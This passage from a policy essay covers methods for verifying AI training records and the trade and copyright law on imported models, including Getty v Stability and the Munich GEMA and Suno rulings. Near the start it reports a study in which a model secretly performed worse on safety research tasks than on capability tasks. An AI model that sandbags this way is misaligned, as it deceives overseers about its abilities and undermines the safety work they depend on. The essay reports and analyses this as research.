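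Such mistakes are easy to make because post-training uses so many environments, which are practice tasks and the programs that score them. Anthropic has thousands. 凤凰网科技 reports that the company has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents. A regulator who read a two-page description of the company's post-training would not find the faulty environments.

Even a developer with all its own records may not find the cause of a behaviour. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published in November 2026, examined why GPT-6 Astra secretly did worse on some safety research. On matched programming tasks, the model completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16 per cent when OpenAI presented it as improving AI's capabilities. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had essentially no gap. OpenAI found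 that the gap grew during reinforcement learning (the reward stage of post-training) and was associated with the model's ethical doubts. It did not find the exact cause.

Saved checkpoints can help date a change. If a behaviour appears at some point and then stays, an investigator can test the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. With 64 checkpoints, this takes six tests. A gap that grows gradually, like the one OpenAI found, has no single starting point, and knowing when it grew doesn't explain why. To test a suspected cause, the developer would have to repeat the training without it.

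A law could therefore reasonably require developers to keep checkpoints, scoring programs and settings. If it required them to explain every unwanted behaviour, even the best-informed developers couldn't yet comply.

### Records made during training

An attestation is a signed record made during a training step so that others can check it later. Several other methods let an outsider check whether a record fits the finished model. These methods have reached very different scales.

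| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Scale tried so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hashed log** | Data, programs, settings, checkpoints | Codes that expose any later change to a file | Routine for files of any size |
| **Signed bill of materials** | The same, recorded by a neutral platform | A signed list of what went into a model | Small models for tables and images |
| **Retraining sampled segments** | Checkpoints, settings and data in order | A match or mismatch for each segment | One stage of a model with a billion weights |
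| **Proof of training data** | The same, with a random order fixed in advance | Evidence that the log fits the checkpoints | A model with 124 million weights |
| **Zero-knowledge proof** | Secret data and weights | A short proof that anyone can check | A model with 10 million weights |
| **Chip reports** | Measurements made inside the chips | Signed totals of computing | Designs only |

### Hashed logs and signed lists

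A developer keeps a hashed log by recording a hash of every data file, program and checkpoint, and including the previous entry's hash in each new entry. If it sends the latest hash to a regulator every day, it cannot later alter an old entry without causing a mismatch with the hashes the regulator holds.

The developer doesn't have to reveal the files to do this. It can add a secret random number to each one before hashing, so that nobody can test a guess about the contents against the hash. Cryptographers call the result a commitment. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) describes two essential properties of a commitment. The commitment discloses nothing about the contents, and the developer cannot later pass off different contents as the original. A developer could commit to its training data during the run and show the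 data to a regulator only if a dispute arose.

At one gigabyte a second, a single computer could hash all 21.6 terabytes of the K2-Horizon training data in six hours. Storing the files costs more than hashing them, which is why the K2 Team deleted most of its checkpoints. But a hash proves only that a file has not changed since the developer logged it, so the developer could have logged one dataset and trained on another.

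*AIBoMGen*, by Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), moves record-keeping from the developer to a training platform that someone else runs. The developer sends the platform its data, starting model and settings. The platform does the training, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs a list of them, called a bill of materials. Anyone can check the signature with the platform's public key. In tests, the platform reliably detected unauthorised changes to the recorded files, and making the record added negligible work.

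Vandendriessche and colleagues allow only approved training methods on the platform, because a developer who could run its own programs there might falsify the record. For now, these methods cover sorting and prediction tasks with tables and images, and nobody could train a leading language model this way. The researchers suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a platform, and that sealed areas inside chips could later let developers run their own programs safely. But earlier versions of these sealed areas have leaked secrets.

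The signed list is still much better evidence than a list that someone writes afterwards. The researchers compare it with ALOHA, a program that compiles bills of materials from the descriptions of models on Hugging Face. ALOHA cannot detect a false description because it does not monitor the training.

Even a correct list leaves gaps. If the developer started from another company's model, the platform can record that model's hash but not its history. It would also hash a pirated book or a poisoned text the same way as any other file.

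### Repeating part of the training

A regulator who has the checkpoints, the settings and the data in the order it was used can check a log by repeating parts of the training run. The regulator picks random segments and retrains the model from the checkpoint at the start of each segment to the next one. The result should match the saved checkpoint, apart from small differences that arise because chips can add the same numbers in a different order.

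Suppose the developer of the 32-billion-parameter model saved 1,000 evenly spaced checkpoints, and the regulator repeats 60 of the training segments between them. If 5 per cent of the segments are false, the regulator has about a 95 per cent chance of repeating at least one false segment, by the same formula as for food samples. The check takes 6 per cent of the original run's compute, or about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, which would take a thousand of the chips in the earlier example about five days.

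This check is good at exposing a largely invented history, but it would catch a developer who hid something in only one segment just 6 per cent of the time.

The OLMo 2 experiment on membership inference showed that outsiders can repeat a stage of training from published records. That stage took about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, one ten-thousandth of the compute used in the 32-billion-parameter model's first run. Checking a commercial model would also require the developer to hand over its data and checkpoints, which are among its most valuable secrets.

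Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed some checks that need less computation. The developer commits in advance to a random number that fixes the order of the data, so it cannot choose an order that supports a false account of the training. A model also briefly predicts recent training text better than other text, so if the log places an article just before a checkpoint, that checkpoint should predict the article unusually well. To test this, the checker only has to run the model, which takes much less computation than training it. The main experiments used GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million weights. This kind of check can show that the developer used the listed texts, but a few unlisted ones could easily go undetected.

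### Proofs that keep the data secret

A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer prove a statement about its training without handing over the data or the weights. Balan and colleagues give three conditions: an honest developer can convince an honest checker of a true statement, nobody can convince the checker of a false one, and the checker learns nothing except that the statement is true. For training, the statement would be that a certain algorithm, applied to the data the developer committed to, produced the weights the developer committed to.

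Checking such a proof takes little computing, but producing it takes far more than the training itself. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) tested a method on an image model with 10 million weights. Anyone could check the proof in 130 milliseconds, but producing it took 15 minutes per training step, so 100,000 steps would take nearly three years. The 32-billion model has 3,200 times as many active weights, so proving its whole training would need a far faster method.

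The proof also starts from the committed data, so it cannot show that the developer obtained the data lawfully or described it honestly. Balan and colleagues found in 2025 that no existing system could prove every stage, from collecting the data to answering a user, and that current methods did not fully cover data cleaning and processing. For example, cameras can sign a photograph when they take it, but cropping the picture breaks the link to the signature. Software can sign the cropped version, but then the checker has to trust the software.

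The same technique could solve a smaller problem for a model that people use only through a service. The operator could commit to the model that the regulator tested, and later prove that a particular answer came from that model and not from a cheaper replacement.

### Reports from the chips

Chips could measure the training directly. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that would report how much computing a run used, how the chips were connected and perhaps what data they processed. Such reports would suit a compute threshold well, because they wouldn't depend on the developer's arithmetic or on a guess about D, the amount of training data.

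*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes one design. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that monitors all data going in and out. The second processors would combine their measurements and sign a statement such as "this model was trained with less than *X* total FLOP", without revealing the exact number. If someone tried to open an enclosure, it would erase its secret signing key and could also destroy the chip.

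Such chips could also certify that nobody had ever trained a model above a certain size on them. The other methods can't do this, because they start from a run that the developer chose to record. But the certificate would cover only those chips, not older or foreign ones.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but several technical problems remain, and early versions might be less secure. The enclosure would have to resist attacks by governments, and every country involved would have to trust the factories that made it. O'Gara and colleagues add that the reports must not expose trade secrets or let governments spy on ordinary users. They also list the cost and the time needed for large-scale use as open problems. An importing country could not rely on such reports until developers had replaced many of the chips they use now.

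### Training that nobody recorded

Most of these methods can show that a recorded run took place. Showing that no other run did requires accounting for all of a company's chips. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job, with the chip-hours it used, the model and the data, and that auditors check the log. They want to slow AI development by limiting the share of computing that goes into making models more capable. They consider the basic version too easy to cheat, but think extra measures could hold the error to about 6 per cent, even if a company tried hard to deceive the auditors.

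A 6 per cent margin of error is quite small for a company-wide total, but much too large to rule out a secret training run. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Six per cent of that is about $600 million. If a chip-hour costs $2 and the chips perform as in the earlier example, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, so $600 million would cover four such runs. The real figures will differ, since some of the money goes on buildings and networks, but the margin would have to be several times smaller to rule out even one such run.

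This gets harder as developers become better at training with little compute. backslashN worried that Anthropic's figures were bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large groups of chips, because smaller, unmonitored groups might soon be enough to train a dangerous model. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute it takes to produce the dangerous abilities. Nesov estimated that reproducing one of Anthropic's strongest models with the newest methods would still take about 10^26 FLOP.

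A secret run can also affect a model whose own records are perfect. Suppose a developer trains a teacher model on pirated books, using chips that it doesn't report. The teacher then generates a trillion tokens of synthetic text, and the developer trains its official model on them with a complete, signed log. The signatures are genuine, and rerunning any segment of the training reproduces the logged result. A regulator could prevent this only by requiring the same records for every model that generated training data, and for every model that helped to train those models. Many developers already use text from older models that have no such records, and nobody can make an attestation for a run that has ended.

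## Imported models whose training broke the importing country's rules

Officials may have good evidence that an imported model's training broke their country's rules. For example, the model might recite a pirated novel, or a former employee might have leaked the developer's emails. But the officials still need a legal power to act, and the developer usually trained the model in another country, where the training may have been lawful. Trade agreements also limit what a country can demand of foreign producers.

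### From tuna to shrimp

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods, lets a country apply its product rules to imports if it treats them no worse than similar domestic goods. Disputes over tuna and shrimp have tested whether a country can apply its process rules to imports too.

In the eastern Pacific, yellowfin tuna often swim beneath dolphins, and crews that net them together can drown the dolphins. American law banned tuna from countries whose fleets killed dolphins at more than 1.25 times the American fleet's rate. Mexico complained, and in September 1991 a GATT panel ruled in its favour. The panel reasoned that how a crew catches a tuna does not change the tuna, so the American law was an import ban rather than a product rule. It also held that GATT's exceptions for protecting animals and conserving resources did not cover animals outside the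 United States. A second panel ruled against the United States in 1994, after a complaint from Europe. GATT's members never adopted either report, so neither became binding.

The World Trade Organization (WTO), founded in 1995, took a different approach. American law also banned shrimp imports from countries that did not require trawlers to use turtle excluder devices, trapdoors that let sea turtles escape the nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO. In 1998 its Appellate Body accepted that the ban could fall under the exception for conserving natural resources, even though it concerned fishing in other countries.

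The United States still lost, because it had applied the ban unfairly. It had demanded essentially the same programme everywhere and negotiated seriously with countries in the Americas but not with those in Asia. It had also turned away shrimp caught with the devices if the exporting country had no approved programme. The United States then agreed to accept any programme that protected turtles about as well as its own. Malaysia challenged the revised rules and lost in 2001.

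A country that wants to refuse models because of their training would therefore need a recognised reason and an even-handed rule. GATT's exceptions cover public morals, human health, the products of prison labour, and measures needed to enforce laws such as copyright. The copyright exception may be of limited use, because a developer that copied books in California may not have broken French copyright law. The shrimp rulings suggest that the country should accept foreign controls that work as well as its own. It should also let a careful developer qualify even if its government has no such controls.

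### Production methods "related" to the product

The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires that mandatory technical rules not restrict trade more than necessary. It defines them as rules on "product characteristics or their related processes and production methods". In a 2014 dispute over a European ban on seal products, the Appellate Body said that a production method counts as "related" only if it is sufficiently connected to the product's characteristics. It did not decide whether the European rules on seal hunting met this test.

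A duty to screen training data for planted triggers probably has such a connection to the finished model, since a trigger changes how the model behaves, but a duty to pay fair wages to the people who rate the model's answers probably does not. A country can still adopt the wage rule, but would have to defend it under GATT instead. The seal dispute is encouraging for such a country, because the Appellate Body accepted that moral objections to seal hunting could justify restricting seal products. The European Union still lost, partly because it applied its exception for indigenous hunters unfairly.

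The agreement's definition also covers labels, and its sentence on labels omits the word "related". A mandatory label such as "trained only on licensed works" might therefore fall under the agreement even if the licences make no difference to what the model does. The agreement also requires countries, where appropriate, to regulate a product's performance rather than its design, which favours rules on what the finished model does.

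WTO rulings may be hard to enforce. The WTO's Appellate Body lost its quorum in December 2019, so a country that loses before a panel can often avoid a binding result by appealing, unless both sides have agreed to another way to hear appeals.

### Is a model a good or a service?

Both agreements apply only to goods. A hard disk containing a model's weights is a good, and access to a model on a foreign server is almost certainly a service. A download is harder to classify, because the buyer receives a complete and lasting copy but nothing physical crosses the border. WTO members have debated the status of digital products since the 1990s without settling it.

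Whether an imported model counts as a good or a service affects how much freedom the importing country has. Under GATT, the duty to treat foreign goods no less favorably than domestic ones applies to all goods. Under the General Agreement on Trade in Services, the equivalent duty applies only to the services each country has listed, subject to any conditions it wrote into the list. The services agreement compares suppliers as well as services, which might make it easier to treat two companies differently because of how they trained their models, though no ruling has established this.

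A country could reduce the risk by writing one rule for both downloaded models and models offered as services, applying it equally to domestic developers, and accepting equivalent foreign controls. The EU AI Act already covers both kinds of access.

### Treaty bans on demanding source code

Several newer trade agreements stop governments from demanding a foreign company's source code as a condition of letting it sell its software there. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, also protects algorithms expressed in the code. The ban in the CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement that Britain joined in 2024, covers only mass-market software.

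Under an exception to the ban in the North American agreement, a regulator or court may order a company to hand over code for a specific investigation, inspection or court case, provided the regulator or court protects the code from disclosure. A law requiring every developer to submit its training programs before selling a model would probably breach the ban, but a demand for the same programs after a serious incident probably would not.

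It is unclear whether weights count as source code, since a training program produces them and no person writes them. Training data, contracts and hashed logs are not source code on any ordinary reading, so the bans still allow access to much of the best evidence about data. The bans are a bigger obstacle to checking how a developer rewarded its model, because the scoring programs are code.

### Why Getty dropped its claim about training

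A British case is the best test so far of whether copyright law can apply to an imported model. Stability AI, a London company, developed Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from written descriptions. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, accused the company of copying millions of pictures from Getty's websites to train the model.

In the High Court of Justice case *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), Getty claimed that Stability had infringed its copyright by copying its pictures to train an AI model. British copyright law covers copying in the United Kingdom, but Stability had stored the pictures and trained the model on Amazon's cloud servers abroad. During the trial in June 2025, Getty accepted that it had no evidence of training in Britain, and it abandoned the claim shortly before closing arguments. It also dropped a claim about pictures the model had produced, because Stability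 had blocked the prompts used to make them.

Stability conceded that it had used at least some of Getty's pictures in training, and the model sometimes produced pictures with distorted Getty watermarks. Getty lost because it lacked evidence of where the training had taken place, which nobody can learn from a model's weights.

Each side in Getty's UK dispute over AI images had spent more than £7 million by December 2025, according to *Getty granted appeal bid in UK AI images dispute but costs mount* (Hersey, 2025). After the ruling, Getty said that even well-resourced companies faced significant challenges in protecting their work, Press Gazette reported. Getty also urged governments to adopt stronger transparency rules, according to the law firm Travers Smith.

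### The argument that a model is an infringing import

Getty's remaining copyright claim relied on rules that Parliament wrote in 1988 to stop people making pirate copies abroad and shipping them to Britain. An imported article counts as an "infringing copy" if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. A person infringes copyright by importing such a copy, other than for private and domestic use, if they know or have reason to believe that it is infringing. The law also covers businesses that possess or distribute infringing copies.

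Getty argued that Stable Diffusion fits this definition because training it involved copying Getty's pictures, which would have been unlawful if Stability had done it in Britain. On this reading, it does not matter that the finished model contains none of the pictures. The import rule would then be a process rule that applies British standards to training in another country.

Stability replied that an "article" must be a physical object and that an "infringing copy" must at some point contain a copy. On its reading, the import rule is closer to a product rule, because it depends on what the imported file contains.

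In her ruling of 4 November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith agreed with Getty that an article can be "an electronic copy stored in intangible form" (quoted by the law firm Wiggin, 2025), but she agreed with Stability about the meaning of "infringing copy". In an earlier case, a memory chip in a games console was an infringing copy only while it held a copy of a game. Stable Diffusion's weights had never held a copy of Getty's pictures, so she dismissed the claim.

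The judge relied on expert evidence that one training dataset takes up about 220 terabytes, while the weights of an early version of the model fill 3.44 gigabytes, about 64,000 times less. The weights are therefore too small to store all the training pictures, but they could store a few. The experts on both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce pictures nearly identical to ones in its training data. However, Getty did not allege that the model had memorised any of Getty's works, so the ruling does not decide the case of a model that can reproduce the text of a British novel.

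Getty's best argument is that the judge's reading lets a developer evade British rules by training in a country with looser ones and then distributing the weights in Britain. The judge replied that Parliament could not have meant the import rule to cover something that is not a copy. Her reading fits the word "copy" better, but it leaves the importing country without a remedy when the problem is how the developer trained the model.

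Getty did win a small part of its case on trade marks. Some pictures from early versions of the model carried recognisable Getty or iStock watermarks, which infringed Getty's trade marks in Britain regardless of where the model was trained. The judge could assess the watermarks by looking at the pictures, as an inspector can check any product rule by examining the product.

### The appeal

In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the import claim. She called the question novel and important, and said reasonable lawyers could disagree about it (*Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, High Court of Justice, 2025). She also formally dismissed the claims Getty had abandoned, but had the order record the abandonment so that nobody could later suggest a court had decided them. She refused Stability permission to appeal against the trade mark findings (Popple and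 Acton, 2026).

Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. The BPI, which represents British record companies, intervened. No judgment had appeared by early December.

The judge made further findings in case a higher court disagreed with her about the word "copy". She found that people in Britain had downloaded Stable Diffusion many times, perhaps millions, and that each download was an import. She also found that Stability had distributed the model through Hugging Face and had known enough to be liable. Its staff had discussed the watermarks internally, and in one exchange described watermarked pictures as half the data. If Getty wins on the meaning of "copy", these findings would largely establish Stability's liability.

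Rules against importing such models would not cover a model offered only as a service. Customers of Stability's DreamStudio sent requests to servers abroad and never received a copy of the model, so Getty accepted that nothing had been imported. If Getty won, developers could therefore have a reason to stop publishing weights in Britain and offer the same model as a service from abroad.

### Two rulings from Munich

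A week after the High Court's ruling, a regional court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters. The case concerned the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT would reproduce in response to simple prompts. The court held that OpenAI's models stored the lyrics and that this storage was itself unlawful copying. German law allows copying for text and data mining, but the court held that this exception covers analysing works, not memorising them in a finished model. It also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI could appeal.

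The Munich and London courts disagree less than their results suggest, because GEMA showed that its works were in the model and Getty did not try to. GEMA's approach is useful to an importing country because a memorised text is in the weights wherever the training took place. But it protects only works that someone can extract, and models memorise little of most books.

The same court went further in a case against Suno, an American company whose model generates music, by ruling on training that took place in the United States. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court decided German law on collecting societies gave it jurisdiction, then applied American copyright law, spending 30 pages on fair use. It found that Suno had no lawful access to the songs because it had taken them from YouTube by getting around download restrictions. It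 also found that the model had memorised songs, and compared this with how an MP3 file stores compressed music.

This approach avoids the problem that defeated Getty's claim, because the court did not require the training to have happened in Germany. But it enforces American rules rather than German ones. It would not help if the training was lawful where it took place, or if nobody could establish where that was.

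### Britain's decision to wait

The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) followed a consultation that received 11,520 responses. The government had preferred to let developers train on copyrighted works unless the owner opted out, but most respondents rejected this, and the government no longer prefers it. The report acknowledges that developers often train models where copyright law is most flexible.

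Some respondents wanted British copyright law to apply to models trained overseas, but the government did not adopt this proposal. It plans to continue monitoring "global developments and judicial outcomes" for AI systems developed abroad. It also wants any new enforcement measures to preserve Britain's access to the latest technology, which is a reason to be cautious about import bans. For now, the Court of Appeal's interpretation of the 1988 copyright law may matter more than any new policy.

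### How patent law shifts the burden of proof

Courts have faced a similar lack of evidence in disputes over how a product was made. Suppose a company patents a new way to make a drug, and a rival imports identical tablets from a factory abroad. The tablets may not reveal which method the factory used, and the patent owner cannot inspect the factory.

Article 34 of TRIPS, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, shifts the burden of proof in disputes over patented processes. Courts must be able to order a rival manufacturer to prove that it used a different process. If it fails to do so, the law presumes that it used the patented one. Each country can apply this presumption in either or both of two cases. The first is when the product is new, since a new product is less likely to have several known methods of manufacture. The second is when the rival probably used the patented process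 and the patent owner made reasonable efforts to find out but could not. Courts must also take account of the rival's interest in protecting its trade secrets.

Article 34 covers only patented processes, so it does not apply to copied books. But it requires WTO members to provide a presumption about foreign production, so such a presumption is compatible with trade law in at least one area. The American presumption about forced labour in Xinjiang works similarly.

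French senators proposed a bill on AI systems' use of protected works in December 2025, and the Senate passed it in April 2026. Under the bill, a court would presume that an AI system had used a protected work if something about the system's development, deployment or output made that likely. The developer could rebut the presumption by proving that it had not used the work.

In a resolution of March 2026, the European Parliament asked for a similar presumption that would apply when a developer has not met its transparency duties. The resolution also calls for European copyright law to apply to any generative model on the EU market, wherever it was trained. Recital 106 of the AI Act already states this principle.

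| Text | Trigger | What would rebut the presumption | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TRIPS, Article 34** | An identical product, which is either new or probably made by the patented process | Proof that the maker used a different process | Binding on WTO members |
| **French Senate bill** | A sign that makes use of the work likely | Proof that the developer did not use the work | Passed by the Senate, but needs the National Assembly's approval to become law |
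| **European Parliament resolution** | Failure to meet transparency duties | Proof that the developer did not use the work | Not binding, and the Commission would have to propose a law |

Both European texts concern whether a developer used a work, not whether the use was lawful. A developer that could not rebut the presumption might still have a licence or rely on an exception for data mining. The French presumption would have helped Getty little, because Stability had conceded that it used some of Getty's pictures. A law for imported models would also need to address where training happened, either by presuming that it happened in the importing country or by making the location irrelevant, as the European Parliament wants.

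### The case for presuming that a developer used a work

The main argument for a presumption is that only the developer has the records. The developer can search its own data, but an author has to rely on the tests described earlier, which miss most texts that a model saw only once. Lawyers often place the burden of proof on the party that can produce the evidence more cheaply, which here is the developer by a wide margin.

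A presumption also changes what developers do before any dispute. At present, a developer that deletes its records makes a claim against it harder to prove. If missing records counted against the developer, keeping them would be safer. The European Parliament's version would also make vague training summaries riskier, because a developer that omitted required details would have to answer claims that a fuller summary might have prevented.

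A milder alternative, which TRIPS permits, is to let a court decide a case on the evidence it has if one side refuses without good reason to provide information. The judge in the Anthropic case did something like this when he held gaps in the company's records against it. This is easier to defend than a general presumption, but it applies only after an author has sued and persuaded the court to order disclosure, which few authors can afford to do.

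### Weak triggers

The French bill's presumption has a broad trigger, so critics can reasonably object that a court might apply it on weak evidence that a model was trained on a particular work. For example, a model can often summarise a novel that it never trained on, because its training data included reviews of the novel.

Suppose a developer trained a model on 100 of 1,000 novels, and the model can summarise 90 of those 100 and 450 of the other 900. If a good summary triggered the presumption, it would apply to 540 novels, of which the developer used only 17 per cent. Suppose instead that the trigger is a long passage recited word for word, and testers get the model to recite one from 20 of the novels the developer used and from one that it didn't. The presumption would then be right 95 per cent of the time, but it would not cover the other 80 novels the developer used.

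How strong the trigger should be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A fairly weak trigger does limited harm if the developer has a searchable index of its data and can rebut a false claim quickly, but it could be ruinous if the developer has to hire experts and go to trial for each book. A law could accept strong signs, such as a recited passage or server logs of the developer's crawler, from any author, and let weaker signs justify only a confidential search of the developer's data.

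The European Parliament's trigger doesn't rely on ambiguous signs, because a developer can control whether it meets its transparency duties. But a late or incomplete summary is weak evidence that the developer used any particular poem, so the trigger makes more sense as a penalty for secrecy than as a basis for inferring that the poem was used.

### Proving a negative

Developers also object that they would have to prove that a text was not used in training. A drug maker can rebut the patent presumption with factory records showing the process it used. An AI developer would have to show that the text appears nowhere in trillions of tokens, including in quotations, translations and synthetic text from other models.

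Checking whether a model was trained on a disputed work is manageable if the law defines the task narrowly. A court could appoint an expert to search the complete training data for long passages from the work, under a duty of confidentiality like the one in patent cases. The developer would also have to show that the data it handed over was the data it trained on. Hashed logs and checkpoints saved during training would help prove this. The law could then accept a search that finds no such passages as enough, even if the model might have learned something about the work from a review or from another model's output.

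A firm that fine-tunes a foreign model could not do even this, because it has no access to the original training data. The presumption would punish it for another company's secrecy. It would be fairer to apply the presumption to the original developer and require the firm only to request and keep the developer's declaration. The same difficulty arises with models trained before developers had any duty to keep records. A legislature could limit the presumption to training that starts after a certain date, but this would leave out today's models.

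### Trade friction

A presumption that applies equally to domestic and foreign developers may still affect foreign ones more, because most leading models come from abroad. The foreign developers' governments could challenge it at the WTO or retaliate directly. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered unfair to American technology companies. Developers could also withhold their models from a small market.

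Supporters can cite Article 34 and the shrimp rulings. A presumption that a foreign developer can rebut in several practical ways, including an audit in its own country, looks more like the revised shrimp rules than the original ones. That similarity would help in a legal dispute, but it would not stop a larger country from retaliating.

### Downloadable weights and foreign services

A ruling against a model is useful only if someone can enforce it, and courts in different countries disagree about whether their import laws cover digital files. In the United States, the International Trade Commission can block imported articles that infringe American patents or copyrights. It can also act on wrongs committed abroad. In 2011 a federal appeals court upheld its power to exclude railway wheels made in China with stolen trade secrets. A similar rule for models could cover a developer that trained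 on stolen data abroad.

But the same court limited this power in *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* in 2015. ClearCorrect's partner in Pakistan designed digital models of each patient's teeth and sent the files to Texas, where ClearCorrect printed physical models and used them to make plastic braces. The commission held that the files infringed a competitor's patents and ordered the company to stop importing them. The appeals court overturned the order by two votes to one because it read "articles" in the tariff law to mean "material things". Under that reading, the commission could probably exclude a hard disk containing a model's weights, but not a download of the same weights.

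The British judge gave "article" the opposite meaning, although she was interpreting a different law. If the Court of Appeal agrees with Getty on what "copy" means, Britain could treat a download as an unlawful import, while the American commission could not.

The United States has other powers over foreign software. In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus programs to Americans, under rules on the security of technology supply chains. People who already had the software could legally keep using it, but the ban also stopped the updates that antivirus programs need to stay useful. A similar ban would have less effect on a model that people had already downloaded, because the model would keep working without updates.

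| | Downloadable weights | Foreign service |
|---|---|---|
| **Import rule in British copyright law** | A download is an import, but the model must be an "infringing copy" | No import takes place |
| **US International Trade Commission** | No power over downloads | No power |
| **Who can receive an order** | The developer, hosting sites and local businesses that use the model | The operator, and local companies that resell access or process payments |
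| **Effect of an order** | New downloads may stop, but existing copies remain | The operator can switch off access for the whole country |
| **Effect of a promise to retrain** | Old copies stay the same | All customers get the new model |

By December 2025 Stability had retired every version of Stable Diffusion in the dispute, which was one reason the judge saw no need for a stricter order. However, Stability could not retire the copies people had already downloaded. Even if a court ordered a hosting site to take down a model, anyone with a copy could upload it elsewhere.

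Local businesses are easier to reach than foreign developers. British law covers companies that import an infringing copy or possess one in the course of business, if they know or have reason to believe that it infringes. If Getty wins its appeal, a British advertising agency that runs a downloaded model could be liable, even if the developer is out of reach. World IP Review reported during the trial that declarations about training might become key to copyright compliance. A declaration could protect a careful business, but a declaration that listed pirated books would give the business reason to believe that the model was unlawful. Developers might therefore publish less unless the law also required them to disclose their training data.

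A service is easier to stop, because a court can order the operator to block customers in the country. If the operator ignores the order, officials can turn to internet providers and payment companies. Customers may get around a block with software that hides their location, but a hospital or bank is unlikely to rely on a service it can reach only that way. Finding a legal basis for the order is harder. Since using a service does not import the model, officials would need a rule that covers offering the service to local customers, as the EU AI Act does, or evidence that the model's answers break the law.
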